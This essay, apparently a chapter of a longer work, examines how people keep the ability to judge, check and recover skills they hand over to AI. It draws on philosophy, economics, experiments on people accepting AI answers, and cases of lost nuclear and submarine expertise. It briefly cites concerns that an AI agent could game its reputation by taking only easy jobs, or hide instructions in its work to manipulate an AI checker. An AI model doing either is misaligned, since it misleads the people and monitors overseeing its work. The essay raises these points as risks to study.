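Track records are more useful. Nguyen (2020) reports in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that Goldman considers them the most promising clue, and gives a mechanic as an example. If a car would not start this morning but starts after the mechanic works on it, the driver has evidence of the mechanic's skill without knowing anything about engines. The newsletter team could likewise count how many of last year's boiler dates were right.

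However, a track record contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so it works best for goods whose quality is easy to see. It also goes out of date when a developer replaces one model with another, which happens several times a year. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents should hand out work, adds that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs.

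*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little chance of settling the disputed question themselves but, unlike him, doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them a better-justified opinion.

Other substitutes also depend on somebody noticing errors. Rival suppliers protect the newsletter team only if it can tell whose articles are better. Under a liability rule, someone has to discover an error and show that the AI made it before the AI company pays. If the company had to pay for every missed error without that step, the team's judgement would not matter, and the housing association would keep the whole 500 hours it saved, however careless its staff were.

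Inspectors do better, because a few skilled people can protect everyone else. Few diners have met the official who inspects the restaurant's kitchen, and they don't need to know what the official knows. A society could therefore stay safe even if it let most people lose a skill, as long as it kept enough inspectors and kept training new ones.

### Where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen explains why this sort of protection works in some fields and not in others. He calls a field obvious if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed. For example, anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Few passengers understand aeronautical engineering, but they can see that planes seldom crash, so they have reason to trust the profession as a whole and therefore the licences it issues.

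In subtle fields, outsiders have no such test. Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Some subtle fields are linked to obvious ones, which helps outsiders judge them. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and their reactors work, so an outsider has a reason to trust the physicists too.

A cognitive island is a subtle field with no link of this kind, so people need expertise of their own to recognise an expert. Nguyen thinks morality and art are the most likely examples. He allows that perfect islands may not exist, but some fields, which he calls cognitive swamps, come close. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders could have checked in principle but found too obscure to check in practice.

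Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful on an island, although some philosophers think that anyone who needs it there is unable to find it. A person with a fairly sound moral sense can pick a good moral adviser and learn from them. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick someone who makes his judgement worse, and will then use that judgement to pick the next adviser. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He stresses that people can end up in one without being lazy or malicious, since they have only their own flawed judgement to choose with. He concludes that people with poor judgement cannot rely on experts on an island to correct it.

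People can check most of what they hand to AI today. A boiler date is either right or wrong, and people can eventually see whether advice about damp has left a wall dry. In the autumn, the newsletter team gave the AI a task that is harder to check when it let the AI choose the topics. It is hard to test from outside whether the newsletter treats a quarrel between neighbours fairly, or whether it gives tenants what they ought to know and not merely what they like to read.

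Losing one's judgement is worse in such cases than elsewhere. A team that has forgotten about plumbing can ask a plumber, but one that has gradually taken its idea of a fair newsletter from the AI's newsletters will tend to find them fair, and may choose a human editor who agrees. Nguyen writes about human advisers and does not discuss this case, but his argument seems to apply to it. The argument does not establish how quickly people's standards drift towards those of an AI system.

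### The intelligent customer

The International Atomic Energy Agency and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expect the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer". The operator may hire a contractor for work it cannot do itself, such as designing a component or analysing a safety risk. But its own staff must understand why the work is needed, specify what the contractor should deliver, supervise the job, and review the result as technical experts.

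This rule requires roughly the steps listed for judging a delegate. The operator must employ people who know enough to recognise a bad job, but they need not be able to do the whole job themselves. The rule therefore allows specialization as long as the operator, as customer, can still tell what it is getting.

In 1998, safety inspectors audited Dounreay, a nuclear site on the north coast of Scotland that its operator was preparing to dismantle. They reported that the operator depended so heavily on contractors, and had let its own management and technical staff become so weak, that it was poorly placed to carry out the dismantling. Reorganisations over several years had caused this.

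The rule is expensive because in most years the operator pays for expertise that seems to duplicate the contractor's. Nuclear operators accept this partly because they need a licence to run a site. A newsletter doesn't need a licence, so its team would have to impose the rule on itself, perhaps by having one member write every third repair article by hand.

An intelligent customer also needs a supply of experienced recruits. People usually learn to recognise bad engineering by doing engineering, and a nuclear operator can hire someone who spent ten years working for contractors. If AI also did the contractors' work, those jobs would no longer produce people with that experience. Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern about apprenticeships. Junior staff build expertise through narrow, repetitive tasks, the tasks organisations are likely to hand to AI first.

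### Is checking easier than doing?

How much skill a customer has to keep depends on how much easier it is to check work than to do it. AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth argued about this online in 2022.

Christiano thinks that checking work is usually much easier than doing it, and many cases support him. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and many people who could never invent a good recipe can recognize one by tasting the dish. If this holds for most work, people could let AI do nearly all of it and keep control with a fraction of the skill needed to do it themselves.

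Wentworth replied in an essay called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Someone doing a job can stick to methods they know are safe, but a checker has to handle whatever work they are given. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The newsletter's writer can easily get the date of the boiler inspection right by copying it from the engineer's letter. A checker who sees only the finished page doesn't know which sentences came from letters and which the AI made up, so they have to look up every one.

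Wentworth also gave an everyday example, portable air conditioners with a single hose. They blow air out of the window, which draws warm air into the home through gaps elsewhere. He thought buyers rated them highly because they noticed the cold air but not the warm air coming in. Christiano thought the resulting loss was smaller than Wentworth supposed, so buyers might not have chosen badly.

Both seem right about some work. Checking is easy when there is a definite test, as with a sudoku or a program that must produce known results, but hard when something is missing, as when a repair article never mentions the gas tap. Nothing on the page points to the omission. Even where checking is easier than doing, people may learn to check by doing, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests.

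### People who could check and don't

Christiano's claim is about what people can do if they try. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether they do try. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone who can add can check the answer, even if they could not have found the right one.

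Some participants could consult an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, while they worked. Shaw and Nave had given it hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. Nobody had to consult it or accept its answers.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they rejected its answer only 20.2% of the time, which is about as bad as the careless staff in the email example. People with AI also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Their confidence was not significantly lower if the AI had given them more wrong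 answers.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of one's own reasoning. They accept that surrender can be the best policy when the AI is better than the person.

Their own figures show that surrender can raise people's scores even when the AI is often wrong. If people go on solving 71.0% of puzzles when the AI is right and 31.5% when it is wrong, they do better with it than without it as long as it is right more than 36% of the time. Even an AI that was wrong on half the puzzles would have raised their average from 45.8% to about 51%. Most AI systems that people use at work are right far more often than that. But a puzzle score counts every mistake equally, and nobody has to spend 20 hours sorting out a wrong answer to a puzzle.

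Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others unlimited time. When the AI was wrong, people who used it at least twice solved 20.4% of the puzzles without the limit and 12.1% with it. A worker who has to approve 200 AI replies before lunch is under similar time pressure.

Motivated people rejected many more of the AI's wrong answers. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without these incentives. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the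 puzzles on which the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had to work without it.

These figures may not apply directly to offices, for several reasons. The AI's wrong answers were the ones people already found tempting, and it gave them far more often than people had reason to expect. People also chose whether to consult it, and those who found a puzzle hard may have been more likely to. GPT-4o is well behind current systems, though that matters less because the researchers had told it what to say.

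The third experiment still shows that people who judge poorly have not always lost the ability to judge well. Nobody taught the participants how to solve the puzzles, yet a little money and immediate feedback doubled the share of errors they caught. An employer could easily offer the money, but immediate feedback would be harder to provide, because people at work seldom find out straight away that an answer they approved was wrong. With a credence good, they may never find out.

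### Can a second AI do the checking?

If people check badly, they could have another AI system check instead, as the newsletter team did in the summer, and this can work well. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. It found more bugs than the company's paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these false alarms than the model did alone.

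In the email example, suppose that staff catch 20% of the errors and a second AI catches three quarters of the ones they miss. Together they catch 80%, and the association gains 300 hours without anyone relearning anything. But if the second AI shares the first one's blind spots and catches only a quarter of what the staff miss, together they catch 40%, and the association loses 100 hours. The second AI's value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first, which Kim, Garg and colleagues' results put in doubt.

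Tomašev and colleagues also point out that a malicious agent could hide instructions in its work to manipulate the AI system checking it, a risk that a newsletter editor reviewing the work by hand does not face.

Someone also has to judge the checker. One way is to plant mistakes and count how many it finds, much as Shaw and Nave did with their participants. The housing association's staff could do this even if they were poor at spotting errors, because they would know where the planted mistakes were. They would need some knowledge of the subject to plant realistic ones, but much less than to find every mistake themselves.

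### Arranging work so that people can check it

Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating only work that somebody can check. Their main rule, "contract-first decomposition", requires the delegator to have a precise way to verify a task's outcome before delegating it. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task into smaller ones until existing tests can verify each part.

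Under this rule, the newsletter team would have to ask for something more specific than a good article about damp. It might first ask for a list of the flats that have reported damp, with a link to each report, and then for the advice that a named repair manual gives on each problem, with page numbers. A team that knew little about damp could check both.

They describe four ways of checking. The delegator can inspect the result, or a trusted expert or auditor can do so. The delegate can also supply a mathematical proof that it ran a particular program correctly, though this doesn't show that it was the right program. Finally, several AI agents can judge the result, with a payment for those who side with the majority. Agents that share a blind spot would then earn money by agreeing on the same mistake, so Goldman's worry about the guru's followers applies here too.

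The proposal also requires an agent to deposit money before it starts, which it can lose if the work turns out to be bad. For subjective work, however, the scheme counts the work as successful unless the delegator objects within a set time. This gives little protection to a delegator who can't recognise bad work.

Tomašev and colleagues see this weakness and want to avoid a future in which people are "able to delegate, but not accurately judge the outcome". They suggest that the system should sometimes give people tasks that AI could do more efficiently, just to keep them in practice. Reviewers would have to write down their reasons or imagine how the work might fail. Junior staff would get tasks slightly beyond their ability, with less help from AI as they improved. The system would demand attention only for important or uncertain decisions, because people who have to approve everything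 soon approve it without reading.

The paper proposes a design but reports no trial of it. Contract-first decomposition looks most promising for work with definite tests, such as programming, and least promising on Nguyen's islands. A team that split the task of writing a fair account of a neighbours' quarrel into checkable parts could verify every date and quotation and still not know whether the account was fair. The rule also works only if someone knows which checks to ask for. A team that had forgotten about gas taps would not think to check whether the article mentioned them.

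Careful checking also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues expect some AI agents to skip it to charge less, which would leave poorer users with unchecked work. They want compulsory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. Practice time for people probably needs a similar requirement. The hospital administrator who dismissed the request for practice time might have answered differently if every hospital had to allow it.

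## Which handovers can be undone?

If the hospitals in Ehsan and colleagues' study had switched off their AI, the dosimetrists would probably have regained their old speed at manual planning with practice. A hospital that had trained no dosimetrists for thirty years would have to look elsewhere for someone who could plan by hand, and might not find anyone.

### What it is worth to be able to go back

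In 1974, economists worked out how much more careful people should be with choices they can't reverse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* reaches much the same conclusion. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it can't restore a valley it has already flooded. If people are likely to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an option value on top of the enjoyment they get from it now.

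Suppose the newsletter team's own repair articles are worth 10 in each of two periods. The AI's articles are worth 12 in the first period. They are worth 12 in the second period too, unless the developer brings out a new model that writes badly about old buildings, in which case they are worth only 4. The chance of this is *p*. If the team can then go back to writing its own articles, delegating is worth on average

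12 + 12(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 24 − 2*p*

If the team can't go back, it has to put up with the bad articles, and delegating is worth

12 + 12(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 24 − 8*p*

| What the team does | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Never delegates | 20 | 20 |
| Delegates and can go back | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Delegates and can't go back | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| Waits one period, then decides | 21.4 | 20.8 |

Delegating is better than never delegating at any value of *p* if the team can go back, and at any *p* below 0.5 if it can't. So when the choice is between delegating now and never, irreversibility changes the right decision only if the AI is more likely than not to let the team down. At *p* = 0.3, the team should delegate even though being unable to go back leaves it 1.8 worse off on average.

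Sometimes the team would do better to write its own articles for one period, see how the new model works for other housing associations, and then decide. Waiting is worth 22 − 2*p*, which is more than irreversible delegation when *p* is above one third. Arrow, Fisher and Henry were thinking of cases like this, in which irreversibility matters even when failure is fairly unlikely. But waiting helps only if the team learns something in the meantime, and it won't if every other association is waiting too.

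The team doesn't need to recover all of its old skill either. If its articles were worth only 8 when it started writing again, delegating would be worth 24 − 4*p*, which is at least 20. The team could regret delegating only if those articles were worth less than 8, so the risk of regret depends heavily on how much of a skill people keep and how fast they recover the rest.

### How quickly people get a skill back

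People lose a lot of skill in the first year or so without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined the results of many experiments in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer into roughly the bottom tenth of the original group. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

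But people often relearn what they seem to have forgotten much faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and timing himself as he learned the same lists again. After a month, he still needed about a fifth less time than at first. Meaningless syllables are about the hardest thing to retain, and people retain thoroughly practised skills much better. *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill* (Fleishman and Parker, 1962) tested people up to two years after they had trained on a simulated flying task. They had lost very little skill and regained it within the first few minutes of practice.

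Some knowledge lasts for decades. In *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984), Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. They forgot a good deal in the first three to six years, then almost nothing more for about 25 years.

Airline pilots have long delegated most of their flying to automatic systems, so they are a good test of what happens to a skill professionals rarely use. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still control the plane by hand, though they seldom did. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck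 and Hoermann, 2016) gives more reason for concern about the physical skill, because it found that pilots with less recent practice also steered less accurately.

Airlines treat this loss as something to manage. In the United States, a pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days has to requalify before carrying passengers, usually in a simulator session rather than by returning to flight school. The Federal Aviation Administration also recommends that pilots fly by hand when they are not busy.

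This evidence suggests that experienced people can undo most handovers, but that mental skills, which people mostly hand to AI, will take the longest to recover. It doesn't show how long a doctor would need to recover from years of working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' detection rate for only three months after the AI arrived, so nobody knows whether a few weeks without it would have brought the rate back up. The evidence also offers no reassurance about trainees who delegated from the start, since they have nothing to relearn.

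### People who could go back and don't

Someone who could recover a skill may never try to. Huang and Vishnoi show how this can happen in their model of a learner who delegates more whenever AI does the better work. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and the AI's skill stays the same. If the learner gives AI a share *x* of her tasks, two equations describe what happens next:

change in skill = skill × (1 − skill) × [(1 − *x*) × (1 − skill) − *Δ* × *x* × skill]

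change in *x* = *κ* × *x* × (1 − *x*) × [(1 − skill)² − (1 − AI's skill)²]

In the first equation, she learns from the tasks she does herself and forgets when she delegates, and *Δ* sets how fast she forgets. In the second, she shifts towards relying on herself or the AI, whichever has the smaller squared error, at a speed set by *κ*.

If she kept *x* fixed, her skill would settle at the same level wherever she started. With *Δ* = 2 and a third of her tasks delegated, that level would be half of full skill. Because she keeps adjusting *x*, she instead either reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses the skill completely. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. Suppose *Δ* = 2 and both she and the AI start with a skill of 0.5. She ends with full skill if she begins by delegating slightly less than a third of her tasks, and with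 none if she begins by delegating slightly more.

Better AI enlarges the range of starting points from which a learner ends up with no skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, even an equally skilled learner has to start below one ninth to stay on the safe side, and a learner with a skill of 0.5 has to start lower still. Better AI also makes the early gains last longer, so the learner has less reason to worry.

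But the same equations imply that as AI improves, losing the skill does less harm to each person, even though more people lose it. A learner who delegates everything is left with the AI's squared error, which is 0.25 if the AI's skill is 0.5 and 0.04 if it is 0.8.

In the model, she can regain the skill if she stops delegating, because it grows from any level above zero. With *x* = 0, the first equation gives 5.6 units of time to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 and another 10.2 to reach 0.9. Her skill stays low because the AI's work is better whenever she compares it with her own, so she keeps delegating.

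A break from AI could take her back over the boundary, and she could then keep the skill if she resumed delegating at a low level. Huang and Vishnoi also consider a learner who adds a penalty to each delegated task to account for the skill she is losing, much as a maximizer would count the internality. With an AI skill of 0.8, adding 0.21 to the AI's squared error makes her delegate as though its skill were 0.5, so she stays on the safe side of the boundary from many more starting points.

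Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a guide to the kinds of outcome that are possible, and they did not fit it to real learners. Most of the variations they tried have the same two end states. If the learner can gain some skill by studying the AI's answers, the lower state rises above zero but does not disappear.

### A permanent loss that depends on an assumption

Park, Kim and Han (2026) are much more pessimistic in *The enrichment paradox*. In their model, too, skill and delegation affect each other, and they simulate 100 people who also copy one another's habits. If AI is less than 80% as capable as a human expert, the simulated people keep more than 80% of their skill. They keep 59% if AI is 85% as capable, and only 16% if it is 90% as capable. Based on exam and coding scores, Park, Kim and Han estimate that AI has been past this threshold since GPT-4 in 2023, though they accept that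 such scores may overstate what AI can do in real work.

Park and colleagues also argue that the loss is practically permanent. They write that a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover from a decade of delegation. If they are right, stepwise delegation is far more dangerous than the relearning experiments suggest.

The argument rests on how their equation describes learning:

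change in skill = *α* × (skill + *ε*) × (1 − skill) × (1 − *x*) − *β* × skill × *x*

The *α* term represents learning and the *β* term represents forgetting. Because the equation multiplies the speed of learning by the skill a person already has, someone with little skill learns slowly. The number *ε*, set at 0.01, keeps learning from stopping when skill is zero. Even so, a person with no skill learns about 25 times more slowly than one with half of full skill.

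In Park and colleagues' model, the near-permanent loss of capability follows almost directly from their choice of first axiom, that learning requires existing capability. They nevertheless say that irreversibility "is not assumed but emerges mathematically" from this part of the equation. Caosun and Aral's skill equation produces no such loss, because practice restores skill fastest when a person has lost the most. The mathematics cannot show which equation is closer to the truth.

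The equation also implies a faster recovery than the paper suggests. With no delegation, going from zero to half of full skill takes about 4.6/*α*. Park and colleagues give roughly 1/(*αε*), or 100/*α*, which is more than 20 times as long. Their estimate would be correct if learning stayed as slow as it is at zero skill, but learning speeds up as skill grows.

They do get centuries if *α* is very small. When they fit the model to 15 countries' scores on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, they estimate *α* at 0.013, apparently per year. On the paper's scale, the average 15-year-old in 2003 had 0.64 of full skill in mathematics. At the estimated rate, getting from zero to 0.64 without any AI would take almost 400 years, yet the 15-year-olds had done it in about ten years of school. If *α* instead measures how fast a country's average changes, rather than how fast a child learns, it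 can't be used to estimate how long people would take to relearn something while the schools are still open.

This model and Huang and Vishnoi's both represent skill as a single number, so a lapsed expert with a skill of 0.1 learns as slowly as a beginner at the same level. Ebbinghaus, Fleishman and Parker found that relearning is faster than learning for the first time. Both models therefore overstate how hard it is for people who were once good at something to go back to doing it themselves.

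Park and colleagues write that the data support their rates of forgetting but not the threshold or the lack of recovery, which nobody has tested. Even the rates are rough. In one study, 38% of pilots failed tests of whether they knew what was happening during a flight, and they treat this as a 38% fall in the average pilot's skill, though a pilot who failed may have lost much less than that, or more.

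The paper's simulations of compulsory practice look more useful, though they depend on the same equations. With AI at 90% of expert ability, people keep 16% of their skill if nobody makes them practise, 31% if they do a fifth of their tasks without AI, and 53% if they do two fifths. The paper describes the first improvement as preserving 92% more skill, which is true, but the increase is from a very low level.

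### When nobody else has kept the skill

A person or team can usually recover a lost skill because other people still have it. If the newsletter team forgets how to write, it can hire a writer or take an evening class. If a whole society loses a skill, it has nobody to learn it from, so slow learning from near zero, as Park and colleagues assume, is more plausible for societies than for individuals.

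Books and records are of limited help in undoing a handover. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed people who had designed nuclear bombs at American laboratories. Much of the designers' knowledge was tacit, meaning that they had learned it by doing the job and could not fully write it down. Their computer programs for predicting how a bomb would behave left out some of the physics, so designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. They developed that judgement by working beside older colleagues and seeing how their own designs performed in tests.

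The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if testing never resumed, the designers' judgement could disappear as they retired, even if every blueprint survived. Later designers would then have to reinvent part of the work. They noted that other countries had needed years to build their first bomb, even with a great deal of help. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the Second World War, but Britain still took almost six years to test its own after deciding to build one in 1947.

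Something like this later happened on a small scale. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge of nuclear weapons no longer knew how to make a material used in one of its warheads. It had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. The agency worked out how to make the material again, but it spent $69 million on the problem and fell about a year behind on the warheads.

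Britain had a similar experience with submarines. After designing the Vanguard class in the 1980s, it ordered no new design until the Astute class in 1997. By then the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had shed most of its workforce. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its technical staff and left more decisions to the contractor, so it was no longer much of an intelligent customer. By 2009 the programme was almost five years late and more than 50% over budget. *Learning from Experience* (Schank et al., 2011), a RAND study, attributes much of this to the lost expertise, though the yard had also struggled with new design software.

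The yard recovered partly by bringing in engineers from Electric Boat, an American company that had never stopped designing submarines. The first boat entered service in 2010, and others followed. If every submarine yard in the world had stopped work in the same decade, nobody would have had the experience to help.

People recovered the skill in each case, but doing so was slow and expensive. These skills faded because nobody ordered the work, whereas with AI the work continues and only the human practice stops. This could make recovery easier, since people would still have good examples to study and an AI to ask. It could also hide the loss for longer, because good work would keep arriving after a profession had forgotten its craft.

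### Where the next experts come from

A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything, because they all eventually retire. If careers last 40 years and members are evenly spread in age, a profession that stops recruiting still has half its members after 20 years. Those who remain all have at least 20 years of experience, so the quality of the work may not fall for a long time.

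Firms have good reasons to cut junior posts first. A junior lawyer who spends a year checking contracts is learning to be a senior lawyer, but the firm pays her mainly to check contracts, which AI can now do for less. If the firm trains her anyway, a rival can hire her as soon as she becomes useful. Part of the benefit of training therefore goes to other firms, so each firm would like the others to provide it. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models firms that slow long-run growth by automating entry-level tasks, because beginners no longer learn from the experts they used to work beside.

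There are signs that this has begun. *The Capability Transfer* collects figures on young workers, including American payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the others. Employment of more experienced workers in the exposed occupations did not fall comparably. In May 2026, the job site Indeed had 7.5% fewer advertisements for entry-level jobs than a year earlier, and 14.7% more for senior ones.

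AI may be responsible for only part of this. The European Central Bank attributes most of the weakness in Europe's youth employment to a cooling economy, and the OECD says language models appear to play a limited role. In spring 2026, American employers planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before. A field that takes on a fifth fewer beginners would still have experts, though eventually about a fifth fewer.

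*The Capability Transfer* suggests that firms would have trouble seeing the damage in time. In its model, juniors become seniors only by practising on tasks that AI doesn't cover, and there are fewer of these every year. A firm eventually hires more juniors in proportion to seniors, because juniors with AI can do much of what seniors used to do. But it stops producing its own seniors unless it deliberately gives juniors the remaining difficult work and makes them answerable for it. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, but the loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050.

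The exact dates come from a simulation, and nobody has measured its most important input, the speed at which AI takes over expert work. The delay is easier to believe, since seniors take years to train and decades to retire. In the option value example, the team saw the bad articles in the second period and could go back at once. A firm that discovers a shortage of seniors in 2035 can start training beginners that year, but it won't have new seniors until some time in the 2040s.

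### Can a whole society's knowledge run down?

People learn from strangers as well as from senior colleagues. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public website where other programmers answered them and anyone with the same problem could find the answer. The site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014. According to *The Capability Transfer*, it received about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began long before ChatGPT was released, but became much faster afterwards.

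*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what could happen if this spread. Good decisions require general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People gain both when they work on a problem. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something she can share. Sharing it mostly helps others, so she ignores that benefit when deciding how hard to work. Once AI can repair her system for her, she works less, and other people learn less from her.

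Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision *X*, which is high when people are nearly right about the world. It changes like this:

1 / (next period's *X*) = 1 / (*X* + what people's efforts add) + how much the world has changed

The last term accounts for knowledge going out of date, as when a new disease appears or a programming language changes. In a subject that never changed, the term would be zero and *X* could not fall, however little effort people made. The model therefore applies better to software or medicine than to Latin grammar.

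General knowledge can run down to nothing and stay there only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that people cut their effort by more than 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%. When *X* is already small, maintaining half as much of it takes only a quarter of the effort. If the elasticity is 2, halving *X* also halves people's effort, but the remaining effort is more than enough to maintain *X*, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge shrinks further.

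When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge, but that knowledge returns to a healthy level from any starting point above zero. When the elasticity is above 4, a society keeps plenty of general knowledge if it has more than a threshold amount, and loses all of it if it has less. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond a certain accuracy general knowledge always collapses. In both cases, people's welfare rises at first as AI becomes more accurate, then falls.

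In the model, a society can undo the damage if it acts early enough. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator suspend the AI's advice for a time, so that people have to learn for themselves again, and then allow it back with a limit on its accuracy. This works only if general knowledge is still above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, general knowledge would keep shrinking even if nobody used AI.

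Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the externality is real but doubt the collapse. They point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. They expect it to be low for doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect, and higher where nobody checks how hard people try. An elasticity of 4 would be large compared with most estimates of how much individual workers change their hours in response to pay, which are below 1. Effort at learning might respond more strongly than hours do, but an economy-wide collapse seems unlikely on these figures.

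They also object that the basic model lets AI use general knowledge but never add to it. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, has given biologists much new knowledge. AI can also help a doctor publish a report on an unusual case that she would never have found time to write up herself. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. In one extension of their model, AI produces some general knowledge without human effort. The state with no knowledge then disappears, but a state with little knowledge can take its place, so better AI could still leave people knowing less.

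Stack Overflow's decline does not settle the argument. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may be reasoning as much as ever in private chats with AI, so the knowledge may have moved instead of shrinking. Those chats might be enough for the AI companies, which can learn from them, but they would not help a beginner who wants to read how someone else solved the problem.

They think that limiting AI's accuracy is politically hopeless, since no company wants to make its product worse and any country that required limits would fall behind. They would put more effort into collecting and sharing what people learn. The original model also supports this, because better sharing in that model always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

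The literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the people in the model are all alike and live for one period, so none of them is an old expert who teaches and corrects others because she cares about the subject or her successors. Anthropologists think that grandmothers played a large part in human evolution by helping to feed and raise the young after their own childbearing years. Robbins argues that senior experts do something similar for knowledge, and that AI doesn't weaken their motives, because they were never working just to solve their own immediate problems. Even a few such experts would keep general knowledge above zero, as AI's own discoveries do in Acemoglu and colleagues' extension of the model. She would pay them to check what AI produces and to turn the mistakes they find into better standards and training material.

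Her objection is a good one, and it makes the loss of junior posts more important. The senior experts of 2026 often learned their subjects by doing the sort of beginners' work that firms now give to AI. They can preserve a field's knowledge for the rest of their careers, which may be 20 or 30 years, but after that its survival depends on whether anyone trained their successors.

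## When is an outcome that nobody chose a cause for regret?

Programmers emptied Stack Overflow without ever deciding to as a group, because each of them got answers sooner by asking an AI. Whether they should regret the result depends partly on how much it matters that nobody chose it. The economist Alfred Kahn thought it could matter a great deal, and used a train as an example.

### The Ithaca train

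Until May 1959 a passenger railway served Ithaca, the town in New York State where Kahn taught. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts, the train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather. People drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to keep the service going, so it closed the line, and the commuters were dismayed.

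In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), Kahn argued that none of these travellers had made a mistake. One more ticket would not have saved the train, so it made sense to ignore the train's future when deciding how to travel on a sunny Tuesday. But each bus trip also counted against keeping the train. The railway had to decide whether to keep the line by adding up thousands of these small choices, and the same people might have voted to keep it if someone had asked them directly.

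Kahn suggested testing cases like this by having each resident compare how much they would have pledged every year to keep the train with how much they spent on tickets. Suppose 10,000 residents would each have pledged $30, mostly to have something to fall back on in a snowstorm, but spent only $10 each. If the line costs $200,000 a year to run, the railway closes it because it takes in only $100,000, although the line is worth $300,000 to the town. If the line costs $400,000, closing it is right because it costs more than it is worth to the town, though the commuters may be just as dismayed.

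Their dismay therefore doesn't show that the town lost out. Kahn had no survey of what people would have pledged, only his own report that he would have pledged more than he spent. So Futility Closet goes beyond the evidence when it calls the closure an outcome "that no one preferred".

Delegation to AI can remove options in the same way. If every housing association in a city lets AI write its newsletter, the city's freelance editors will find other work. When a newsletter wrongly accuses a tenant of something, the associations may wish an editor were still available, and they might gladly have paid a little each year to keep one in business.

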